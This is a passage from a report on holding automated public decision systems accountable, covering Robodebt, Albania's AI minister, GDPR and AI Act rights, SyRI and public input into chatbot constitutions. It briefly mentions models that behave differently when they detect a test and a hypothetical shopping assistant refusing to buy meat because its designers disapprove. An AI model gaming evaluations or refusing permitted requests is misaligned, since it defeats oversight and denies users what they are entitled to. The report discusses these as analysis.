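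The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, began an inquiry in 2017. Senior officials supplied a new legal opinion that supported averaging. When the Ombudsman pressed them for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 warning with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. The human services department contributed a good deal to the Ombudsman's report, which concluded that the scheme's rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited the report against journalists, welfare groups and a Senate committee. The inquiry ended up protecting the scheme because the Ombudsman had depended on the officials under investigation for information.

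Some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled debts on the ground that an average could not prove them. But the tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level, and the department corrected the individual cases and otherwise carried on as before. In 2018 a private law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, but nobody finalised it or acted on it. The government conceded only in November 2019, after two people had taken it to the Federal Court and its own Solicitor-General had advised that averages alone could not establish a debt.

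### Who paid for Robodebt

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Eureka Street's *Robodebt* puts the cost to the government at A$565.2 million, so the scheme failed even to save money.

According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, on top of about A$112 million paid in 2022. SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the new sum, an average of A$3,800 each. Some will wait until at least mid-2028 for individually assessed payments. The compensation holds the organisation to account, but taxpayers fund it.

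Holding individuals to account proved harder. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, and found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Anti-Corruption Commission referred neither to prosecutors because it thought the admissible evidence insufficient. Key admissions from its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial. An inquiry can thus get better answers than a court would and still be unable to use them to punish anyone. A public finding of corruption is itself a consequence in Bovens's broad sense, though Wilson's came nine years after she misled the Ombudsman.

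The anti-corruption commission cleared Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that the commission considered him entitled to rely on his department's advice. Morrison welcomed the findings and said the advice had been wrong, according to AAP's *Grossly disappointing*. Trusting false advice does not make a minister corrupt, but Morrison had signed the minute saying that the law would have to change, and the proposal that went to cabinet a few weeks later said the opposite. Parliament could reasonably ask a minister about that difference without suspecting him of dishonesty.

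The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments document the assumptions behind projected savings and give them to the finance department to test. It also wanted the government to publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions and to consider creating a body to audit them. Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek said in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* (2026) that the government had accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for a law on automated decisions.

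### Albania's virtual minister

The ministers responsible for Robodebt could say that officials had misled them. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, put public procurement under an AI minister, Diella, which could not make such a claim. He promised that it would make government tenders completely free of corruption. The national information agency, AKSHI, had developed Diella with Microsoft, and until then it had helped people use the state's online services. Reuters noted at the time that the government had not explained how people would supervise Diella or prevent others from manipulating it.

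The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional, but the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, Diella. Parliament can therefore question him, as it could before. The danger is that officials will tell a losing bidder that Diella made the decision, as though no person then had to explain it.

In October 2025 Rama announced plans for 83 more assistants to record debates and suggest replies, one for each member of parliament from his party. If those members came to depend on the government's software to know what had happened, they would be in much the same position as Australia's Ombudsman.

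That December, anti-corruption prosecutors placed AKSHI's director and her deputy under house arrest on suspicion of manipulating tenders. The allegations may prove unfounded, and they concern the two officials, not Diella. But they show why a promise of incorruptible software is hard to assess, since people still write the criteria for each contract and decide which companies can meet them, even though a program can't be bribed.

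### Power without an author

Diella at least operates under a president's decree. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri points out in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) that many other systems affect the public without any such authorisation. Abiri uses "legitimacy" for what people recognise as rightful, which this report calls perceived legitimacy. He argues that companies which rank speech or write the rules for chatbots already govern, though no political community has made those rules. He says people experience "governance by no one" unless they are given reasons, an identifiable author and a real chance of reconsideration.

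Abiri's main example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. It publishes reasoned opinions, which can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it cannot explain why Meta should have the power to set the rules. He wants legislatures, agencies or professional bodies with public duties to adopt the most important rules, so that people can see who made them and where to ask for a change.

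Abiri also reports research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legal form alone made people regard policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate. Fair treatment had a larger effect. These findings support his view that law influences what people accept. They also show that people may accept a rule they had no part in making because it looks orderly, a danger he calls "legitimacy-washing".

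Robodebt is an awkward case for his remedy of giving a rule a recognised author. An elected cabinet approved the scheme, and few bodies in Australia have a more widely recognised right to make such decisions. But the cabinet paper omitted the averaging, so the cabinet did not know what it was authorising. A recognised author helps only if that author has accurate information about what the rule will do.

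### Rating the present arrangements

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies the six tests described earlier to six existing arrangements, using Bovens's conditions to test accountability. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, gets the top rating, "strong", because it reviews evidence, holds advisory hearings and can recall a product. The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, which Rost includes as a possible model for AI, are also "strong". Britain's AI Security Institute is "adequate". Sentencing software in American states is "strained" because trade secrets block access to information, and the European Union's AI Act is "strained" because it relies heavily on companies to assess themselves. The voluntary safety commitments of leading AI companies are "failing".

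Rost also distinguishes kinds of secrecy. Disclosure would largely solve the problem when a company keeps a simple formula secret. It helps less if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, and it does little if the same company writes the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results, which Rost calls self-referential opacity. Robodebt was the simplest kind, since anybody shown the calculation could have seen what was wrong with it.

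The ratings suggest that legal powers affect accountability at least as much as how advanced the technology is. The FDA has authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, many of them more complicated than sentencing software, yet it still rates higher on accountability. Rost concedes that six cases are not enough to separate the two influences, and that all the ratings are one person's judgement.

The ratings also do not all concern the same actor. Britain's institute scores well partly because it publishes its work and answers to Parliament. But it cannot compel an AI company to provide a model or delay a release, so its "adequate" rating is weak evidence of whether the companies are accountable to it. Rost also looks for "demonstrated enforcement", a stricter test than that of Bovens, who requires only that consequences be possible. Bad publicity is a possible consequence for an AI company, so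 "failing" may be slightly harsh. But publicity depends on outsiders finding out what happened, and Rost's criticism was that they learned only what the companies chose to disclose.

### Examiners inside AI companies

Several companies changed this somewhat after Rost made the ratings. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six members of METR's staff would have access similar to an employee's. The next month, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, would hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Hiring them is part of a voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump in September.

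| Arrangement | Who sets the scope | Who can withhold findings | Who can impose consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff at Anthropic | Anthropic, by granting access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | Others who act on the report |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI and each assessor, by agreement | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Others who act on the reports |
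| Auditors under the accord | Not settled in public by early December | Not settled in public by early December | The accord is voluntary |

Bovens counts voluntary audits as accountability if the other conditions hold, so the fact that the companies invited their examiners in does not by itself disqualify the arrangement. Access also addresses the weakness that ruined the Ombudsman's inquiry, because people who work inside a company can look for records that nobody thought, or wanted, to send them. The Royal Commission recommended giving the Ombudsman a similar advantage by law, through stronger powers to obtain information and a duty on officials to assist.

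A company with the right to redact an examiner's report can make the conclusion hard for others to check, even if it cannot change it, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October report showed. Some redactions are justified, since publishing a dangerous technique would help people misuse it. A regulator with security clearance could read the full report and confirm that the company had removed only what it should.

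Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The two groups have similar access, but METR's staff have less power. Bank examiners report to a regulator that can fine the bank, restrict its business or remove its managers, while METR can publish its findings and hope that a legislature, court or customer acts on them. Some governments have partial powers. Rost notes that European authorities can withdraw systems that break the AI Act, although many member states were late in appointing those authorities, and that California requires companies to report incidents but has no authority over which models they release.

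The White House accord's minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors should be in place. The first auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled what an adequate control is. The companies will also choose and pay these auditors, just as companies choose and pay financial auditors, who therefore have a reason to keep their clients happy. Financial auditors, however, work to standards their clients did not write and can lose the right to practise if they approve false accounts.

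## How people can contest a system's decisions

An auditor can study a program for months without meeting anyone it has turned down. How much those people can change its decisions depends on what they object to.

### Four things to challenge

Suppose a city housing office uses a program to predict which applicants will fall behind with the rent. The program adds 25 points for each missed payment and 10 for each recent change of address, and the office refuses anyone who reaches 60. One applicant has two missed payments and two moves on file:

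(2 × 25) + (2 × 10) = 70 points.

A tenant might challenge the data because one of the missed payments on her record belongs to another tenant with a similar name. Without it, her score is 45 and she qualifies. Or the payment may be hers, but she missed it because her benefit arrived late, and under the office's rules, staff should disregard such cases. The record is then accurate, and she is challenging how the office applied its rules.

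Even if the office has the right data and followed its rules, the applicant may challenge the system's objective. She moved twice to escape a violent partner, and she thinks a public landlord should ask who needs a home before asking who is likely to pay. Or she may challenge the use of the system at all, because she thinks a city should not score people who ask for a home, whatever it hopes to achieve.

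| Challenge | Who could hear it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The housing office, then a data protection authority or court | Correct the record and have the office decide again |
| Application of a rule | A senior official, then a tribunal or administrative court | Cancel the refusal |
| Objective | The city council, or a court if the law sets priorities for housing | Adopt a new policy, or strike down an unlawful one |
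| Use of the system | The council or parliament, or a court if the system violates rights | End the system |

The bodies that hear challenges vary by country. If an applicant successfully challenges the data or how a rule was applied, she gets a new decision, but the program continues. Australia's Robodebt program, for example, kept running after tribunal members cancelled individual debts. Changing a system's objective or ending the system would affect every applicant, so courts are warier of doing either at one person's request. They can strike down an unwise objective only if it is also unlawful.

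### Pettit on freedom

The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives one reason why the applicant needs these challenges even if the office usually decides well. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, where nobody has the power to interfere in a person's choices at will. His standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. She would be free if freedom were only the absence of interference, but Pettit thinks she is unfree because she depends on her master's goodwill and has to take care to keep it. By the same reasoning, a housing office that treats everybody well still dominates its applicants if nobody can check it.

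Pettit thinks a government can interfere with people, for example by taxing them, without dominating them if they share control over what it does. Elections give them some control, but a majority can use elections to ignore everybody else, so he thinks people must also be able to contest particular decisions. For this they need reasons they can dispute, a channel for their objections and an impartial forum to hear them. They do not have to win, but in *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit suggests that people who lose under a well-controlled government should be able to blame bad luck rather than a hostile will.

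The philosophers Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the master will almost certainly leave the slave alone, they see little loss of freedom beyond what their own account can explain. On their view, a reliably kind housing office would be much less worrying than Pettit believes. But somebody has to establish that the office is reliable, and objections from refused applicants are a good source of evidence. The two views differ only over an office that everyone knows will always decide well, where Pettit would still want a right of appeal and Kramer and Carter would have much less reason to insist on one.

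### Article 22 and the credit score

In the European Union, the main rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Articles 15 and 16 let people see the data an organisation holds about them and have mistakes corrected. The right to correction may cover only the data, not scores calculated from it. In *Keine Berichtigung von Score-Werten* (2025), the Landshut Regional Court in Bavaria refused to order the correction of a credit score, reasoning that a score is a value judgement and cannot be "incorrect".

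Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

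For some years companies could try to avoid Article 22 by having one company score people and another make the decisions. SCHUFA, a German company, sells banks scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for her data. It gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA also said that its clients made the decisions. The bank could not explain the score either, since it generally did not know the factors or their weights.

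The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low. The EU court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful in such cases unless an exception applied, and the EU court left the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

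This ruling covers only the use of a system without real human involvement. If the housing office buys a score and almost always follows it, the applicant can use Article 22 to object that a machine has decided her case, but not that the score measures the wrong thing. An office can avoid the article by having an official seriously consider each case, and it may be tempted to have the official only appear to do so.

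### A right to an explanation

To contest a score, a person has to know how the company arrived at it. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and supplied a score that suggested her credit was very good. The explanation apparently did not describe the assessment that had led to the refusal.

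In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the claimant was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". The explanation had to enable her to contest the result. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough.

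The housing applicant could then learn that she would have got a home with one fewer missed payment or two fewer moves. She would know to check her payment record. She would also learn that the office counts moves against people, and could raise this with a councillor or a newspaper. But she would not learn from the explanation why the office puts the risk of arrears ahead of need.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company making this objection must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Under the ruling, Austria could not keep a law that normally put trade secrets first. Review by an authority or court is a good compromise for checking one person's case, but outsiders who want to examine the whole system may still learn very little.

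In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice limited when people can demand a detailed explanation of their SCHUFA score. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the court sent four SCHUFA cases back to a court in Dresden. According to Hesse's *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026), SCHUFA does not have to provide further information for the time being, but the ruling makes it easier for consumers to prove their case. Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026) explains that a person can demand a detailed explanation only after a score has had a real effect on a contract. But if SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows shortly afterwards, courts will presume that the score was the reason, so customers no longer have to find proof inside the bank.

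Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects that people can now inspect the system only after it has harmed them. This may be soon enough for someone who wants her own refusal reversed. It is a greater obstacle for a tenants' association that wants to challenge the factors before anyone loses a home over them, because the association has no refusal to show.

German courts have also treated broad challenges by individuals with caution. In OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), an appeal court considered a general claim that automated scoring was unlawful inadmissible because it did not make clear whether it concerned particular past scores or all future ones. A narrower claim succeeded in Bamberg, where, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a court prohibited SCHUFA from producing and passing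 on one claimant's score by purely automated means. The ruling did not affect other people's scores.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act includes a further right to an explanation. Under *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (European Union, 2024), a person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system what part the system played in a decision and what the decision's main elements were. The right applies only if the decision significantly affects her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits and services. The article excludes systems used in critical infrastructure.

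Article 86 is broader than Article 22 because it also covers decisions in which an official took part, so an office cannot avoid it by having an official sign the decision. It is also weaker, because it gives the applicant a right to an explanation but no right to have anyone reconsider the decision.

The AI Act's timetable changed in 2026. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) dates the amending regulation to 8 July and its publication in the Official Journal to 24 July. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those that are part of a product. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026, did not change. Article 86 was originally due to apply from that date, but it covers only high-risk systems, so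 an applicant who relies on it before December 2027 can expect an argument over whether it has any effect yet.

To contest the decision, she must also know that the office used AI. Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* records a grace period for this duty too.

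| EU provision | Data | Application of a rule | Objective | Use of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: access and correction | Yes | No | No | No |
| GDPR: human review under Article 22 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GDPR: prohibition in Article 22 | No | No | No | Only if it decides alone and no exception applies |
| GDPR: explanation of an automated decision | Helps | Helps | May reveal it | No |
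| AI Act: Article 86 | Helps | Helps | May reveal it | No |

None of these provisions lets an applicant demand a different objective. To get one, she would have to persuade the council or show that the current objective breaks another law, such as a ban on discrimination.

### SyRI

A group of Dutch organisations stopped a whole system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which the Dutch government used to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Public bodies pooled up to 17 categories of data on the people living in a chosen area. A secret model then assigned points for signs of possible fraud, with more points for rarer signs. If someone's total passed a threshold, analysts checked the case and could issue a risk report. The report stayed on file for up to two years, and nobody had to tell the person it existed.

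The Hague District Court (2020) refused to hear two writers' claims because they could not show that SyRI had probably processed their data. This requirement was harsh because people were not told when this happened. The court did hear claims from three civil rights organisations and an association representing patients of psychotherapists and psychiatrists, and a trade union joined them.

The judges tested the law against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The government may interfere with private life only if a law allows it and doing so is necessary in a democratic society for a legitimate aim. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered and that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. The court found a pressing need to fight it, since fraud cost the state hundreds of millions of euros. The claimants objected that SyRI's projects had achieved nothing,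 but the court replied that the government did not have to prove in advance that SyRI was effective.

The SyRI law failed in court because it did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting people's privacy. The government described the model as a simple decision tree but would not disclose it, arguing that people might adjust their behaviour. The judges therefore could not tell whether the description was true or the signs of fraud were sound, and they could not see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court could not rule out that the undisclosed model linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. The court also objected that no independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed so much data.

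The court declared the SyRI provisions non-binding. According to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*, the government announced in April 2020 that it would not appeal. The ruling is a clear counterexample to the claim that people can judge a system justified by its results only by those results. The judges did not ask how much fraud SyRI had found, and would have had the same objections if it had found a great deal.

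The ruling still did not ban governments from profiling benefit claimants. The court accepted the system's objective, said that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves, and did not order the government to disclose the model. A government that published its model and had an independent body review each project might well have won. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed another law, which opponents called "Super SyRI", that allows public bodies and some companies to share data to combat fraud and crime.

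### Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make significant decisions by machine alone, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision, hear their objections, provide human intervention on request, and let them contest the result. An applicant in Britain can therefore challenge the data and how a rule was applied much as one in the EU can, but has less ground for objecting to the use of a machine to decide. The difference may be small for a public housing office, because EU governments can also authorise automated decisions by law.

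British courts have also heard challenges to whole systems under Article 8, the basis of the ruling against SyRI. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police over cameras that scanned the faces of passers-by in Cardiff. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where, and because the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. But it considered the effect on Bridges proportionate. As in the SyRI case, the judges objected to missing safeguards and left the government free to try again. The police wrote new rules and later resumed using the technology.

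### Whether human review changes anything

European and British law treat human review as a remedy for automated decisions, but it works only if the reviewer sometimes reaches a better conclusion than the system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. He concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, since they follow bad recommendations and override good ones. He also warned that the policies make faulty systems look safe and let agencies blame the people overseeing them.

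A later experiment supports his first point. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues (2024) at the European Commission's research centre gave 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy AI recommendations about whom to hire or lend to. The professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to bring gains where people were better than the AI to begin with, and losses where the AI was better. A reviewer who has only the information the program used, and is less skilled at using it, will therefore probably make decisions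 worse.

Reviewers sometimes know things that a program does not. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scores reports of possible child neglect, and staff decide which families to investigate. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated that the program alone would have produced a gap of 20 per cent between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The staff's decisions reduced it to 9 per cent. A smaller gap does not prove that more of the decisions were right, but Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow mistaken scores when an earlier fault had caused the program to miscalculate some of them.

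An appeal has an advantage over routine sign-off because the applicant has a reason to look for mistakes and can supply facts the program never had. An official who glances at a score of 70 cannot know that one of the payments belongs to somebody else. Green would go further and require agencies to show, before adopting a system, that their proposed oversight works. This seems reasonable, since an agency can easily test its oversight by putting known errors in a reviewer's files and counting how many she catches.

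### Few appeals and long delays

People rarely appeal when an American Medicare Advantage plan refuses to approve treatment, but most appeals succeed. These plans are private insurance for older and disabled people, and members often need the insurer's approval before treatment. KFF, a health research organisation, found that insurers wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of these refusals, and 81.7 per cent of the appeals succeeded at least in part. Insurers therefore reversed, at least in part, about 306,000 refusals, just under one in ten.

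Staff as well as software make these decisions, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't infer that four-fifths of all refusals were mistaken. But about 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged, and if even one in nine of those was wrong, the insurers left more mistakes in place than they corrected. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that a system works well, though an agency can easily cite it as evidence.

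Those who do persist can wait years. The Austrian phone customer won a final judgment in October 2019, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done enough, although the company had supplied nothing new. The Court of Justice did not rule until February 2025, and the Viennese court still had to apply the ruling. Few people would pursue a contract worth €120 a year for that long. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, decided the case of another man who had first asked for his data in April 2021. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes how a German court rejected a regulator's June 2020 decision after February 2025.

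Rouvroy feared that profiling would leave people without an occasion to object. In *The Ghost in the Legal Machine*, the legal scholar Adam Harkens replies that people can still criticize a system in two ways. They can expose its inaccuracies, which Rouvroy had treated as irrelevant. They can also rely on the creativity of law, since lawyers and judges argue simultaneously about what the facts are and what the rules mean. An advocate might even let the other side introduce algorithmic evidence in order to expose its flaws in front of the judge.

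The SCHUFA ruling is an example of the creativity Harkens had in mind. The GDPR does not define "decision", and SCHUFA had a plausible argument that it only supplied advice. The EU judges interpreted the word in a way that prevented two companies from each referring the customer to the other. Germany's presumption about refusals solved a problem of proof that the judges had left unresolved. Neither solution came from measuring how well the scores predicted repayment.

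But Harkens also warns of "lock-in". Judges tend to continue inherited practices, so if courts accept algorithmic evidence for long enough, it can become the normal way of establishing facts. Delay makes this more likely, because by the time a court rules, an agency may have dismissed the staff who used to do the work, and the company may have replaced the program in dispute. The German rulings of October 2026 concerned information SCHUFA had given in 2023, under a scoring model it was already replacing.

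United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that programs make so many decisions so quickly that ordinary challenges become "largely illusory". This is convincing if everyone has to appeal separately, but less so when thousands of decisions share a rule, because a single judgment can then apply to all of them, as it did with SyRI. The essay also suggests using AI to scrutinise AI. A chatbot could help the housing applicant find the wrong payment and write her appeal in minutes, which might raise the number of appeals considerably. The office might then automate its replies, so that a program would also handle her appeal.

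It also matters who is harmed by a delay. If the office can let the flat to someone else while it considers her appeal, it loses nothing by being slow. Keeping the flat empty would be unfair to the other people on the list, but a rule could require the office to offer her the next suitable flat if it has not answered within a month, which would give it a reason to answer.

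## Democratic control over what systems optimise

Citizens must have the power to change the program's objective if they want the housing office to rank applicants by need instead of by risk of arrears. Sætra's defence of AI policymaking relied on this power. If the public chooses what a system optimises and can change its mind later, the machines and their engineers carry out the public's wishes, and it seems wrong to call the arrangement a technocracy.

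In *Governance of Algorithms*, the philosopher Innerarity (2025) gives the example of the program that assigns pupils to schools in New York City. The city could set it to satisfy as many families' preferences as possible or to give each school a balanced social mix. There are good reasons for both goals, but the program cannot determine which to pursue. Innerarity concludes that such objectives must be set politically and must always remain open to change.

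Diez and Beer (2026), in *The Infrastructural Transformation of the Public*, point out that private firms built many of the systems through which states gather information and act, and that no public ever authorised those systems' objectives. In most cases, governments would therefore have to create democratic control over what these systems optimise.

### Reasons for asking the public

Someone could agree that objectives are value judgements and still want ethics experts to choose them. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare this with letting everyone affected decide. They divide the arguments for public choice into instrumental ones, which rest on its producing better results, and non-instrumental ones, which would hold even if the results were no better.

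One instrumental reason for public choice is that people know their own interests better than experts do. Experts may also share biases that harm certain groups, whose members are unlikely to vote against themselves. Steingrüber and Baum reply that supporters of public choice still have to show how large the experts' bias is and that the public's biases are not as bad. Supporters also have to explain cases in which people seem to vote against their own interests, though people disagree about which cases those are.

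Another instrumental reason comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. Suppose that one of two answers is correct and that voters judge independently, each with a 55 per cent chance of being right. A majority of 101 voters is right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9 per cent. But if each voter has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority of 1,001 is wrong about 99.9 per cent of the time. Real voters also read the same newspapers and persuade one another, so a thousand of them may be no more reliable than a few dozen independent ones. Steingrüber and Baum add that experts could vote among themselves and appeal to Condorcet's theorem too. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, while a common reason for asking the public is that nobody can be sure one does.

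The non-instrumental reasons start from that uncertainty. If nobody can prove which values are right, the designers of an AI system may be imposing their own on everyone who uses it. Steingrüber and Baum think that the main danger is coercion. Suppose an AI shopping assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers disapprove. It gives the user no orders, but it stops her from doing what she wants. To defend public choice on this ground, they say, its supporters must establish four claims:

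1. Designers can coerce people through the values they build into an AI system.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic decision would justify it.
4. Experts could not prevent or justify it in some other way.

They find weaknesses in all four. The user is not coerced if she can easily buy meat herself or switch to another assistant, any more than a vegan supermarket coerces its customers. The second claim assumes that coercion needs a justification. It is awkward for someone unsure about values in general to be sure of that, although people can be more certain of some values than of others. The third leads to a regress, because democratic procedures have their own rules, such as equal votes, which somebody may reasonably reject. People may also agree on so little that designers must still settle most details. Against the fourth claim, experts could ensure that several AI systems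 with different values are always available, or they could assign a probability to each moral theory and pick the option that does best on average.

Averaging over moral theories has the same problem as the council's weighted score for housing policies, because somebody has to choose the weights. Keeping several systems available is a better answer, but it suits shopping assistants more than governments. A benefit claimant cannot take her claim to a rival office with different values, so the argument from coercion is much more convincing for public systems than for most chatbots. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with public input and adding safeguards against AI monopolies.

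### How developers have asked

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public to help write a chatbot's constitution, the list of principles a developer uses to train it. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, a representative sample by age, gender, income and region. They left out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

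Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. Many AI systems can now send emails, so removing that statement today would settle a political question.

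Software then sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they had voted. It scored each statement by multiplying the estimated levels of agreement:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A statement supported by everyone in A and 70 per cent of B has 90 per cent support overall but scores only 0.70. A statement supported by 86 per cent of each group scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second would have entered the constitution, although it has less support overall. The researchers set the cut-off by taking the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.

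Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The first showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively, while the other refused to answer. But they could not directly measure how closely a model followed its principles. In February 2025, *C3AI* noted that researchers had still not investigated whether a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution. A statement could therefore win the public vote without affecting the chatbot.

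Anthropic had no obligation to use the public's constitution in its products, but in 2024 it added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine lets people explain their views at more length. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* calls this a simulated election. Members then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the program revises it for another vote.

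In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 people. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators in 56 per cent of cases, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. Groups became less divided after using the system, but groups that talked without a mediator did not. After members submitted criticisms, the revised statements gave minority views more than proportional weight.

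These results are encouraging, but they come from groups of about five people whose conclusions were not binding. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate. Reading a fair summary of an opponent's view is useful, but it is easier than having to answer that opponent.

Later attempts have kept the developer in charge. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes that the public agree on objectives and experts work out rules for meeting them. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI compared its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world. The participants mostly agreed with the spec, and OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on.

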